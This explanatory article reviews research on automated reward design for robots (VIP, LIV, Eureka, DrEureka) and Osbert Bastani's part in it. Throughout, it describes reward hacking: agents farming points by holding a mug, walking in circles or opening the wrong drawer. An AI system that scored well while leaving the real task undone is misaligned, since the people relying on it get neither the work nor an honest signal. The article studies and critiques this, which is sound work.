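# Osbert Bastani's work on automated reward design: VIP, LIV, Eureka and DrEureka

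## Reward functions, reward hacking and Bastani's part in the research

Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on programming languages and machine learning. Between 2022 and 2024, he co-authored four papers on automated reward design, the attempt to have software write the scoring rule a robot uses to learn a task. Engineers usually write that rule by hand, which is slow, and a robot can learn the wrong behavior from a rule that looks sensible.

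### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behavior to get higher scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a household robot that has to put away a mug. Suppose the mug is on a table and belongs in a cupboard. At every step, the robot's cameras and joint sensors supply a description of the situation, called the state, and the robot picks an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the state. It is usually a neural network, and its choices are close to random at the start. A separate piece of code, the reward function, scores each step. It might add points for bringing the mug nearer to the cupboard and subtract points for breaking it. Training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring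 behavior becomes more common.

What training maximizes is a total over the whole attempt. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total, called the return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A good deal of the trouble with rewards comes from that sum.

The simplest reward for the mug task is a sparse one, which is 1 when the mug is in the cupboard and 0 otherwise. It closely matches what the designer wants, but an arm that moves at random almost never puts the mug there, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and training has no signal to learn from. A dense reward also scores progress, such as reaching the mug, gripping it, lifting it and carrying it toward the cupboard. Adding these intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

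Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to shape a reward without changing which policy is best. Roughly, the designer rewards the change in distance, so that moving the mug a centimeter toward the cupboard adds as much reward as moving it a centimeter away subtracts, and a robot that carries the mug around in a loop gets no extra reward. Most designers improvise instead. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warn that improvised shaping is likely to change the best policy, in which case a perfectly trained robot would do something other than the task.

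### How a sensible reward goes wrong

A designer might reason that holding a mug is better than not holding it, and that putting it in the cupboard is best. The reward function therefore gives a robot 0.1 points for every step with the mug in its gripper and 10 points for placing it in the cupboard, which ends the attempt. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Ignoring discounting, a robot that grips the mug at step 20 and shelves it at step 50 collects 13 points, 3 for holding and 10 for shelving. A robot that grips the mug at step 20 and then stands still until time runs out collects 18. The robot earns more by holding the mug until the end than by shelving it promptly, even though the designer ranked the situations correctly.

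Reward hacking is scoring highly on the stated reward or measure without doing what its designer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it similarly, as an agent exploiting a gap in the reward function while leaving the real task undone. It cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. By that standard, most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree. A robot that hacks its reward has not malfunctioned, because the reward was the only description of the task used in training.

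The mug arithmetic is invented, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a case much like it. In the DoorKey task, an agent on a small grid has to use a key to get through a locked door. A language model wrote the reward function, and one version gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it reward, but it completed the task about 5% of the time.

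Better arithmetic would fix both of these rewards, but not another example from Dharna and colleagues, in which the owner wants a clean house with everything in its place and the reward function rewards minimizing visible clutter. A robot can satisfy that by pushing things under tables or into the wrong cabinets. A mug under the table counts as success however the designer adjusts the points, because the function doesn't measure whether the mug is where it belongs.

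### The reward design problem

In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave the designer's job a formal statement, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, later took over for rewards written as code. It has four ingredients. M is the world the agent acts in: its states, the available actions, and the rule by which actions change states. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer could choose. A_M is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it in M. The fitness function F takes a finished policy and returns one number for how well it performs the task. The problem is to find

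R* = arg max F(A_M(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

The formula reads from the inside out: the designer chooses a reward R, trains a policy on it, scores that policy with F, and keeps the R whose policy scores best. Because F scores only policies, evaluating a single reward function takes a whole training run. In the mug example, F might be the share of 100 attempts that end with the mug in the cupboard. The designer could train on F directly, but F is often sparse, in which case the robot would again wave its arm at random and score zero.

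Either R or F can fail to match what people want. Checking F can reveal a problem with R. For example, the robot that stands holding the mug has a high return and a fitness of zero. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. But people write F too, and there is no other metric to check it against. Suppose F counts the attempts after which no mug remains on the table. A robot that drops the mug in the trash then gets a perfect score. Searching harder for a good R makes matters worse, since the search will favor whichever reward function most reliably teaches the robot to throw the mug away. In their definitions, Ma and colleagues call F the "ground-truth" reward function, though they later concede that it may not fully align with human intent and that nobody has an F for many open-ended tasks.

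Most designers use none of this apparatus. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, half of them most recently for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen judged their attempts by watching the agent after training, and 15 plotted some measure of performance, which amounts to using an F. Six plotted the return from the reward function they were changing, which also rises when the agent has found a loophole. Seven had seen an agent exploit such a loophole.

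Ma and colleagues cite the 92% as part of their case for automation, and add that 89% of those polled called their rewards suboptimal. The closest question in the survey's appendix gives a slightly lower figure. Four of the 24 respondents had seen no suboptimal behavior after training, so at most 20, or 83%, had. The difference hardly matters with so few respondents, from two companies and two American universities. Trial and error is clearly common, but the percentages don't support a stronger conclusion.

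A controlled study in the same paper helps explain why the habit is risky. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a toy grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as often as it can within 200 steps, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The experts had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, or neither. Even in this simple world, 53% of them submitted a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. Like a designer who rewards the robot for holding the mug, they tended to grade each situation by itself, even though the algorithm adds the grades up.

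The formula includes A_M because the choice of learning algorithm also matters. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for the toy world and found that their ranking under one set of training conditions did little to predict their ranking under another. With one of these functions, the agent was fed for roughly 93,000 steps during training when γ was 0.5, and roughly 5,000 when γ was 0.99. A reward function that works well with one learner may therefore have to be redesigned for another.

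### What Bastani contributed

Bastani earned a PhD at Stanford under Alex Aiken, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT with Armando Solar-Lezama, and is now an associate professor at Penn and leads the trustml@Penn group. Bastani joined Penn in 2018 as a specialist in programming languages and machine learning, according to the Penn CIS profile *In the Spotlight*.

That background shows in an earlier approach to reward design. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani have the user write the task in a small formal language, SPECTRL, which a compiler turns into a reward function. In their example, a robot must reach point q and then point p without entering obstacle O or running out of fuel. The user writes `achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)`. The compiler replaces each true-or-false condition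 with a number for how nearly it is met. "Reach q" becomes 1 minus the distance to q, "avoid O" becomes the distance to O, and when two conditions must hold together, the compiler takes the smaller value. It also gives the robot a memory of which subtasks it has finished, because position alone does not show whether to head for q or for p, and it awards partial credit along the way. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in environments where actions have fixed outcomes. In their tests, the trained policies solved every task at least 97% of the time. Eureka instead has a language model write the reward from an English sentence, and it offers no such proof. In SPECTRL the specification serves as F, since the aim is a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying it, so the user still has to specify the right thing. *Compositional Reinforcement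 Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) kept the aim of maximizing that probability.

The four papers on automated reward design came afterward:

- October 2022, VIP: Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a neural network on videos of people so that it could score a robot's progress toward a goal shown in a picture.
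- June 2023, LIV: Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended the method to goals stated in words.
- October 2023, Eureka: Ma and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write reward functions as code and revise them in the light of training results.
- June 2024, DrEureka: Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted Eureka for real robots by adding safety instructions and having the language model choose how to vary the simulator's physics during training.

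Yecheng Jason Ma is the first author of all four papers. According to the contribution note in VIP, Ma developed the method, designed and implemented the models and experiments, led the work on real robots and wrote the paper, all during an internship at Meta AI. Bastani and Dinesh Jayaraman, also at Penn, "provided feedback on the project." According to the note in LIV, Ma conceived the idea, did the implementation and wrote the paper, while Bastani, Jayaraman and two others gave feedback and edited the text.

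The main texts of Eureka and DrEureka have no such notes. Ma worked on Eureka as an intern at NVIDIA, and the paper lists Linxi "Jim" Fan and Anima Anandkumar, both affiliated with NVIDIA, as equal advisers. DrEureka lists Ma and William Liang as equal contributors. Bastani is a co-author of both papers, but his specific contribution to them is therefore unclear, and none of the four papers supports calling him the inventor of the method.

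In *Research Statement*, Bastani briefly describes reward design as a programming task, part of a general goal of making software easier to develop in the age of machine learning. Bastani argues that because reward functions are typically Python code, one may "naturally expect" language models for code to be able to write them, and that feedback from the simulator can then improve the results. Bastani reports that the resulting rewards outperformed human-written ones on a benchmark of dexterous manipulation tasks and that the approach trained a real robot dog, a Unitree Go1, to walk. Bastani discusses the work on formal specifications separately, recommending it when the user already knows the high-level structure of the task.

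The statement does not mention reward hacking, and Bastani is not known to have addressed it in any talk or interview. PRECISE (2022), a research center at Penn, announced his October 2022 lecture there under the title "Towards Verifiable Machine Learning". The lecture was about proving that systems with learned components behave correctly. VIP does discuss reward hacking, but Ma wrote that paper, so its remarks are not evidence of Bastani's views.

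## Rewards learned from video: VIP and LIV

VIP and LIV let an engineer give a robot a task, such as closing a drawer, without writing reward code. VIP needs only a picture of the closed drawer, and LIV needs only the words "close the drawer". Each method's neural network then scores the robot's camera images by how close they are to that goal.

### How VIP turns video into a reward

A video of someone putting a mug in a cupboard shows how the scene looked at each moment but not which muscles moved, so it cannot directly teach a robot arm which actions to take. It does show the order of events, and therefore how many frames separate each moment from the end.

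VIP uses video clips to train a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given situation onward. Ma and colleagues chose a reward that requires no knowledge of the task: 0 for the goal, which is the last frame of the clip, and −1 for every other frame. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with later steps discounted. They justify training on video with a result from optimization theory. The search for the best policy has a dual problem, a search over value functions, whose formula doesn't include actions. The derivation assumes that each action has one fixed outcome. The method also assumes that people in the videos are mostly working toward what the last frame shows.

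VIP has no separate network for the value function. A single image network, φ, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents it, and the value of a frame is minus the distance between its embedding and that of the goal. If d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ is the distance between frame o and goal g, training minimizes

(1 − γ) · mean[d(first frame)] + log mean[exp(1 + γ·d(next frame) − d(current frame))].

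The part before the plus sign pulls the opening frame of a clip toward its last frame. The part after it compares neighboring frames from the middle of the clip. A frame one step earlier than another should have a distance of 1 plus γ times the other's distance. Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.98, so if the next frame is at distance 5, the current one belongs at 5.9. If it sits closer than that, the exponent is positive and training pushes it outward. Without the pull on the opening frame, the network could keep lowering its loss by spreading the frames ever farther apart. (The main text of VIP prints the two distances in the exponent with their signs reversed. The derivation, the pseudocode in its appendix and the later LIV paper all support the version above.)

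VIP pulls together the two frames that are farthest apart in time, and the step-by-step rule spaces out the rest. Earlier methods that learned from the timing of frames did nearly the opposite, pulling neighboring frames together and pushing distant ones apart. When VIP works, the distance to the goal shrinks smoothly as the task proceeds. Ma and colleagues prove that it shrinks at every step of a shortest path if the embedding distance exactly reproduces the true value function, which a trained network only approximates.

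They trained VIP on about 72,000 short clips, 4.3 million frames in all, from Ego4D, a collection of videos that people around the world filmed from their own point of view. They then froze the network and used it on robots, with the fall in distance as the reward:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁).

Suppose a robot's successive camera images have distances of 10, 8, 9, 3 and 0 from the goal picture. The rewards for the four moves are +2, −1, +6 and +3, which sum to 10, the starting distance minus the final one. The robot loses a point by moving from 8 to 9 and regains it on the next move. It gets no reward for standing still, so this reward closes the loophole in the mug example.

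With discounting, the sum doesn't simplify as neatly, but Ma and colleagues split the reward into a small penalty for being far from the goal, −(1 − γ)·d(oₜ₊₁), and a shaping term of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, which doesn't change which policy is best for the embedding distance. That policy may not be the best one for the task. If the embedding mostly reflects where the arm is, a robot can get nearly all the reward by moving its arm to its position in the goal image, even if it leaves the mug on the table.

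Ma and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the design. A single picture cannot express a task with required intermediate steps. A distance is also the same in both directions, although knocking a mug off a table is much easier than putting it back.

### What the VIP experiments found

The main tests used 12 tasks in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm has to do things such as open a microwave or turn a stove knob. Each task was seen from 3 camera positions. Ma and colleagues first used a planner instead of training a policy. At each step, the planner simulated 32 candidate sequences of 12 actions and favored those with the highest total reward. Because VIP's rewards add up to the fall in distance to the goal image, these were the sequences whose last image came closest to it.

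VIP succeeded about 30% of the time with no training on kitchen data, and 44% of the time when Ma and colleagues let the planner try more sequences per step. The strongest rival networks often did worse with more search, which Ma and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. This explanation is plausible, because a wider search should find higher-scoring sequences, and if success falls as scores rise, the score is a poor measure of success. A planner that looks only 12 steps ahead can also fail by favoring short-term gains, but every network was tested with that limit. One rival, a masked autoencoder (a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images), also improved with more search after training on the same videos, though it stayed far below VIP.

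In a separate test, the robot learned a policy by trial and error, and VIP reached a success rate of about 40%. When Ma and colleagues kept VIP's embedding but replaced its dense reward with a sparse one, the robot solved none of the tasks, so the success depended on the dense reward.

To explain VIP's lead, the researchers examined how steadily its reward tracked progress toward the goal. On recordings of successful robot demonstrations, 24% of VIP's step rewards were negative, meaning that the distance to the goal briefly grew. The figure was 32% for R3M, an earlier network trained on the same videos, and 44% for CLIP, a general image-and-text network. When the networks were used only to process a policy's visual input in an imitation test, R3M did slightly better than VIP, at 55.9% against 53.6%, so better image representations in general don't explain VIP's lead.

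VIP's rewards also agreed fairly well with the dense rewards that engineers had written for the kitchen. For 8 of the 12 tasks, the two were highly correlated in at least one of three camera views, with R² as high as 0.95. The test was demanding in one respect, because the data came from a planner that was maximizing VIP's reward, which should expose flaws in it. But an engineer who mounts one camera doesn't know in advance which view will work best, and for the other four tasks no view gave a high correlation. The results support Ma and colleagues' suggestion that VIP has the potential to replace manual reward engineering, but they don't show that it can do so yet.

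On a real robot arm, they used the reward more cautiously. For most tasks, they recorded 20 demonstrations and trained a policy to imitate them, giving each recorded action a weight that grew exponentially with its VIP reward. For closing the drawer, they instead recorded 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. They then tested each policy in 10 trials.

| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward |
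|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

A version of VIP trained only on the robot demonstrations failed every time, so the videos of people mattered. These figures are VIP's most impressive, but they are a weak test of the reward. The robot copied people's recorded actions, some more closely than others, rather than searching for new behavior that would score well, so it had little opportunity to find a loophole in the reward.

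### LIV: goals in words

A goal picture is awkward to supply because someone has to arrange the finished scene and photograph it first. LIV lets the user type the goal instead. Ma and colleagues started from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and continued training it on EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of 90,000 annotated video segments of people working in their kitchens.

The LIV objective is VIP's plus CLIP's. For a clip with last frame g and description l, the CLIP part is

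−log( exp(s(g, l)) / mean[exp(s(g′, l))] ),

where s measures how nearly the embeddings of an image and a sentence point in the same direction, and g′ ranges over the last frames of the clips in the batch. Minimizing it moves the last frame toward its own description and away from other people's. VIP's part meanwhile arranges the earlier frames by how far they are from the last one. If both succeed, the distance to the sentence should also fall as the task proceeds, and the fall can serve as a reward just as before.

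The two parts of LIV's objective, VIP's and CLIP's, are closely related. Ma and colleagues show that VIP's objective becomes CLIP's plus a constant if one replaces the goal image with a sentence and uses a "video" of one repeated frame. They take this as a reason to weight the two parts equally. When they instead combined CLIP's objective with an older time-based one, the best weighting for one environment made training diverge in the other.

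On some recordings of robots outside its training data, LIV's distances tracked progress in detail. In one, a robot putting a hat on a bottle lifted the hat higher than necessary, and the distance to the goal rose at that moment. The paper also shows recordings on which the language reward failed to track progress on the task.

In a harder test, Ma and colleagues measured how often a planner that maximized LIV's reward carried out a written instruction, before and after they fine-tuned the network on data from the test environment. In FrankaKitchen, fine-tuning on 250 demonstrations raised the success rate from 1.3% to 20.0%. In MetaWorld, a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, fine-tuning on 50,000 labeled episodes of random movement raised it from 29.7% to 55.2%.

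The kitchen figure of 1.3% overstates how well the network's reward worked, because each search began with a fixed movement that brought the robot's hand close to the right object. Success was still 1.0% with random instructions, so there is no sign that the reward depended on the instruction at all. R3M did better with random instructions (12.1%) than with correct ones (8.8%), because it rewarded almost any visible change in the scene. After fine-tuning, LIV's success with random instructions fell to zero, as it should if the reward depends on the instruction.

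The LIV paper describes its network as encoding "a universal value function" for goals in words or pictures. On this evidence, the training method was general, but the trained network needed data from each new environment before its language reward was much use. Much of the resulting performance came from those data. LOReL, a reward model trained only on the MetaWorld data, with no videos of people, reached 47.9% there. Pictures seem to have transferred better than words. VIP reached about 30% in the same kitchen with no kitchen data, although with different tasks and planner settings. Before fine-tuning, LIV's distance curves in the kitchen followed visual progress but not progress toward the written goal.

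Ma and colleagues repeated the stronger-optimizer test in MetaWorld by giving the planner three rounds of search instead of one. LIV rose from 29.7% to 34%, and its fine-tuned version from 55.2% to 57.8%. CLIP without fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 14.7%. They again attribute the fall to the stronger search exploiting the weaker reward models, and they count R3M among those models, though its result changed by only 0.2 points.

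### Learned visual rewards since LIV

Bastani also co-wrote a later paper, *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), mostly with researchers at Google DeepMind. It tested LIV on 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets and found that LIV's predictions of progress were random when the goal was given as a sentence. The paper's alternative, which requires no additional training, gives the frames of a recording to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model that handles images and text, and asks what percentage of the task is complete at each frame.

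Ma and colleagues shuffled the frames first, because when the model received them in order, it tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was succeeding. With shuffled frames, it has to judge each picture by its content. They scored the answers by how well they recovered the true order, from −1 for reversed to 1 for perfect. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median score was only 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the model was given one solved example. They then used the percentages to weight demonstrations, much as VIP had done. Of seven real-robot tasks, four improved over plain imitation, one stayed the same and two got worse. The two that got worse had the lowest order scores, so the scores partly predicted where the weighting would hurt.

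In 2026 the field moved to large models trained specifically to grade robots' performance. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate 2,831 robot recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The general-purpose models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The training data for their model included successful recordings paired with instructions the robot had not carried out, so the model had to use the instruction to rate them correctly. Lee and colleagues then used the model to train a real robot arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person marked each attempt instead, the success rates reached 75% and 90%.

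Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made more use of failures in *Robometer*. They trained a model on more than a million recordings, many of them showing failed attempts, partly by having it judge which of two recordings better followed an instruction. In their robot-learning experiments, policies using the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

These models are far more capable than LIV, but a robot can still exploit them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the true signal, the simulator's own record of whether the drawer was open, raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged. RoboReward's model had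 the same problem as Robometer. On a real arm, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with the true signal.

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked fine, because given one successful and one failed attempt, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, however, this dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. Most failures are fumbles that accomplish little, and these raised the average. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes behavior with above-average scores more common. Before training, Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so both kinds of opening became more common and fumbles became rarer.

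LIV has the same problem. In a more restricted set of 20 training runs that used either Robometer or LIV as the reward, 11 made wrong-object failures more common, including some with each reward. Paraphrasing the instruction can also produce contradictory scores for the same recording, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026).

Engineers can't read a learned visual reward line by line, as they can the code that Eureka writes, so Luo and colleagues propose testing it on behavior before training. The engineer runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and checks whether any unwanted outcome scores above the attempts it would replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, including seven whose results they predicted in advance. They also found a repair, which returns every object the instruction doesn't mention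 to its original place after each attempt, then renders the images again and scores those. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it, and success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points with almost no increase in wrong-drawer openings. The repair requires a simulator that can reset the scene, and the check works only for failures someone has thought to label.

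## Reward code written by a language model: Eureka

Unlike LIV and Robometer, Eureka produces a reward that an engineer can read and edit, because a language model writes it as a short Python program. The program reads positions and speeds directly from the simulator, so it needs no camera images. However, Eureka requires a simulator that exposes those quantities and an existing fitness function F.

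### Filling in a template: Language to Rewards

Four months before Eureka, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) also used GPT-4 to produce rewards, but only by calling reward functions that engineers had written in advance. GPT-4 first fills in a form that describes the motion, with blanks for details such as which object the hand should approach and how high to lift it. A second prompt has it turn the completed form into calls to these functions, without inventing new ones. To put an apple in a bowl, for example, GPT-4 might call `set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "apple")` and `set_l2_distance_reward("apple", "bowl")`, which reward a short distance between each pair.

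The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, against 50% for a baseline in which the language model called ready-made movement skills. The form also mattered, because without it GPT-4 often rewarded opening a drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

However, each type of robot needs its own form, and GPT-4 can express only rewards that the prepared functions cover. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that language models should eventually design rewards from scratch. Eureka has GPT-4 do this.

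### How Eureka searches

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. A script extracts that part and leaves out any existing reward function. The variable names show GPT-4 what it can use, such as the positions of the fingertips or the rotation of an object. The prompt adds general advice on writing rewards but no hints about the particular task. The search then goes as follows:

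1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each independently from the same prompt.
2. Eureka trains one policy with each program that runs.
3. F scores the policies, and Eureka picks the program whose policy scored highest.
4. Eureka sends that program back to GPT-4 with a summary of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

A run consists of five such rounds. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per task, for a total of up to 400 candidates. Each round starts from the previous round's winner, even if an earlier program did better, but Eureka keeps the best program so far and returns it at the end.

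Writing 16 programs at once protects against code that crashes. If 70% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, a single attempt would usually be useless, but all 16 would fail only about 0.3% of the time (0.7¹⁶). On a task where 95% failed, all 16 would fail 44% of the time. In practice, the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried.

All those training runs are feasible because the simulator, Isaac Gym, trains policies on graphics processors up to a thousand times faster than conventional simulators. Even so, one Eureka run could take most of a day on a machine with eight high-end processors. As Hazra and Sygkounas (2025) point out in *REvolve*, the search is also greedy, because each round builds on a single winning program. A program with a good idea but a badly chosen number may be discarded, though the independent runs give such ideas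 another chance.

The summary in step 4 is called the reward reflection. F shows which program did best but not what to change, so Eureka also records the value of each part of the reward at regular points during training. One reward for the running humanoid added an exponential of its forward speed to an exponential of its torso height. The speed part rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height part stayed near 3.3. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop any part that barely changes. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and it added a penalty for using energy. At the same speed and height, the two parts would now be roughly 2.9 and 1.1, much closer in size. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

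When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the reward's parts from the feedback and sent back only the values of F, the average normalized score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for robots with many joints and sensors. But even the full reflection consists only of numbers, and Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that quite different failures can produce similar numbers.

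### Reading the code

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's code as "clean and interpretable", and suitable for people to inspect and edit. The main code example in their paper, a reward for turning an object to a target orientation with a robot hand, is a good test of how much this readability helps. In the table below, e is the rotation error, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and w is the speed at which the object spins.

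| Part of the reward | First draft | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20e) | exp(−30e) |
| Distance | d | exp(−10d) |
| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5(w − 0.5)) if w is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × penalty |

The first draft adds the distance to the reward, so the reward is higher when the fingers are farther from the object the hand is supposed to turn. The edit reverses this by using exp(−10d), which is largest when the distance d is zero. The paper presents the edit as an example of changing a component's functional form, but the edit also corrects a mistake.

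Another edit introduces a new mistake. The penalty meant to discourage fast spinning shrinks as the object speeds up. It is about 0.2 points per step just above the threshold of 0.5, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and about 0.001 at 1.5. A hand already over the threshold can therefore avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster. Using 1 − exp(−5(w − 0.5)) would have made the penalty grow with speed, as intended.

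The rotation part has a subtler problem, which readers are unlikely to notice unless they know how simulators represent rotation. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. GPT-4's formula for e doesn't allow for this, so an object in the right orientation can get the largest possible error.

Ma and colleagues may have simplified this example for display, but their appendix includes unmodified output for the same task with the same upside-down penalty, with a threshold of 5. GPT-4's explanation describes it as a penalty for large angular velocities, so a person who read only the explanation would have been misled. The fitness score F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty. F counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row and ignores how fast the object spins, so it could not reveal the error.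 The rise is also weak evidence that the penalty helped, because Eureka trains each candidate only once and results vary between training runs.

To illustrate how readable Eureka's code is, the appendix sets one of its rewards beside a human-written reward for pushing two blocks to two goals. The human version is long and full of disabled lines from earlier attempts. Eureka's is short and tidy, but it uses the position of only one block and rewards that block for being near both goals. Anyone who compares the code with the task can see the problem in a minute, and such errors are much easier to find in readable code than in a neural network. But nobody checks the code during Eureka's automatic loop, which selects among the 400 programs by F alone.

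### Results against human-written rewards

The main experiments covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym, including balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which a pair of robot hands performs tasks such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. Both sets include reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and these served as the human baseline.

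According to the paper's abstract, Eureka, with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties. In the body of the paper, Eureka's rewards matched or outperformed the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The 52% comes from a score that compares three policies. One learned from Eureka's reward, one from the human reward, and one directly from F, which the paper calls the sparse reward. The normalized score is

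(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each name stands for the fitness of the corresponding policy. Suppose the humanoid runs at a speed of 2 after training on F, 6 with the human reward and 8 with Eureka's. Eureka's score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, and the human reward's score is 1 by construction. An improvement of 52% therefore means 52% of the gap between the sparse and human results. In this example, it would correspond to a speed of about 8.1, which is 35% faster than the policy trained with the human reward.

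When the gap is small, the score can be very large. If the sparse policy ran at 5.9, the human one at 6 and Eureka's at 7, Eureka would score 11. Something similar happened in a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, and one Eureka reward scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore clipped every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. The lower limit favors Eureka, because a reward that did worse than training on F counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

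Eureka did better with two rounds of 16 reward programs than with a single round of 32, so revising a program was more useful than writing more first drafts. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Eureka did worse but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. In a different simulator, MuJoCo, Eureka produced a humanoid that ran at 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

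Eureka also beat Language to Rewards by a wide margin on the harder tasks, although the two did about equally well on simple ones such as balancing a pole. Ma and colleagues had to build their own version of Language to Rewards for these robots, and they gave it reward terms modeled on the human-written ones, which should have helped it. But their version weighted all the terms equally and had no rounds of revision, and the original method chose movements in real time with a planner instead of training a policy. The comparison is good evidence for free-form code with these tasks and this training method, but weaker evidence about Language to Rewards as originally designed.

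### Did GPT-4 find new ideas?

Ma and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-4 did well by reproducing human rewards from its training data, because that data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks appeared around then or later. They also checked whether Eureka's rewards behaved like the human ones. For each Isaac Gym task, they scored every step of a robot's training with both rewards and computed the correlation. It was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. They suggest that human rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible, which leaves more room for rewards that are different and better.

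A few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones and still produced better policies. The paper interprets these as new design principles that may run counter to human intuition. One of the printed examples, again for the hand that turns an object, had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward. Its code mishandles the four orientation numbers, so an object facing 180 degrees from its target can earn as much for rotation as a perfectly aligned one. The resulting policy had a normalized score of 1.45, so the reward clearly worked, but it looks more like a bug that training happened to tolerate than a reusable principle. A low correlation is good evidence that Eureka did not copy the human reward, but it is not much of a guide to the quality of the idea.

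### Pen spinning

The best-known demonstration is a five-fingered hand that spins a pen, only in simulation. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that a robotic hand had learned to spin a pen quickly and, for the first time, to match human skill, but the paper reports no comparison with human pen spinners.

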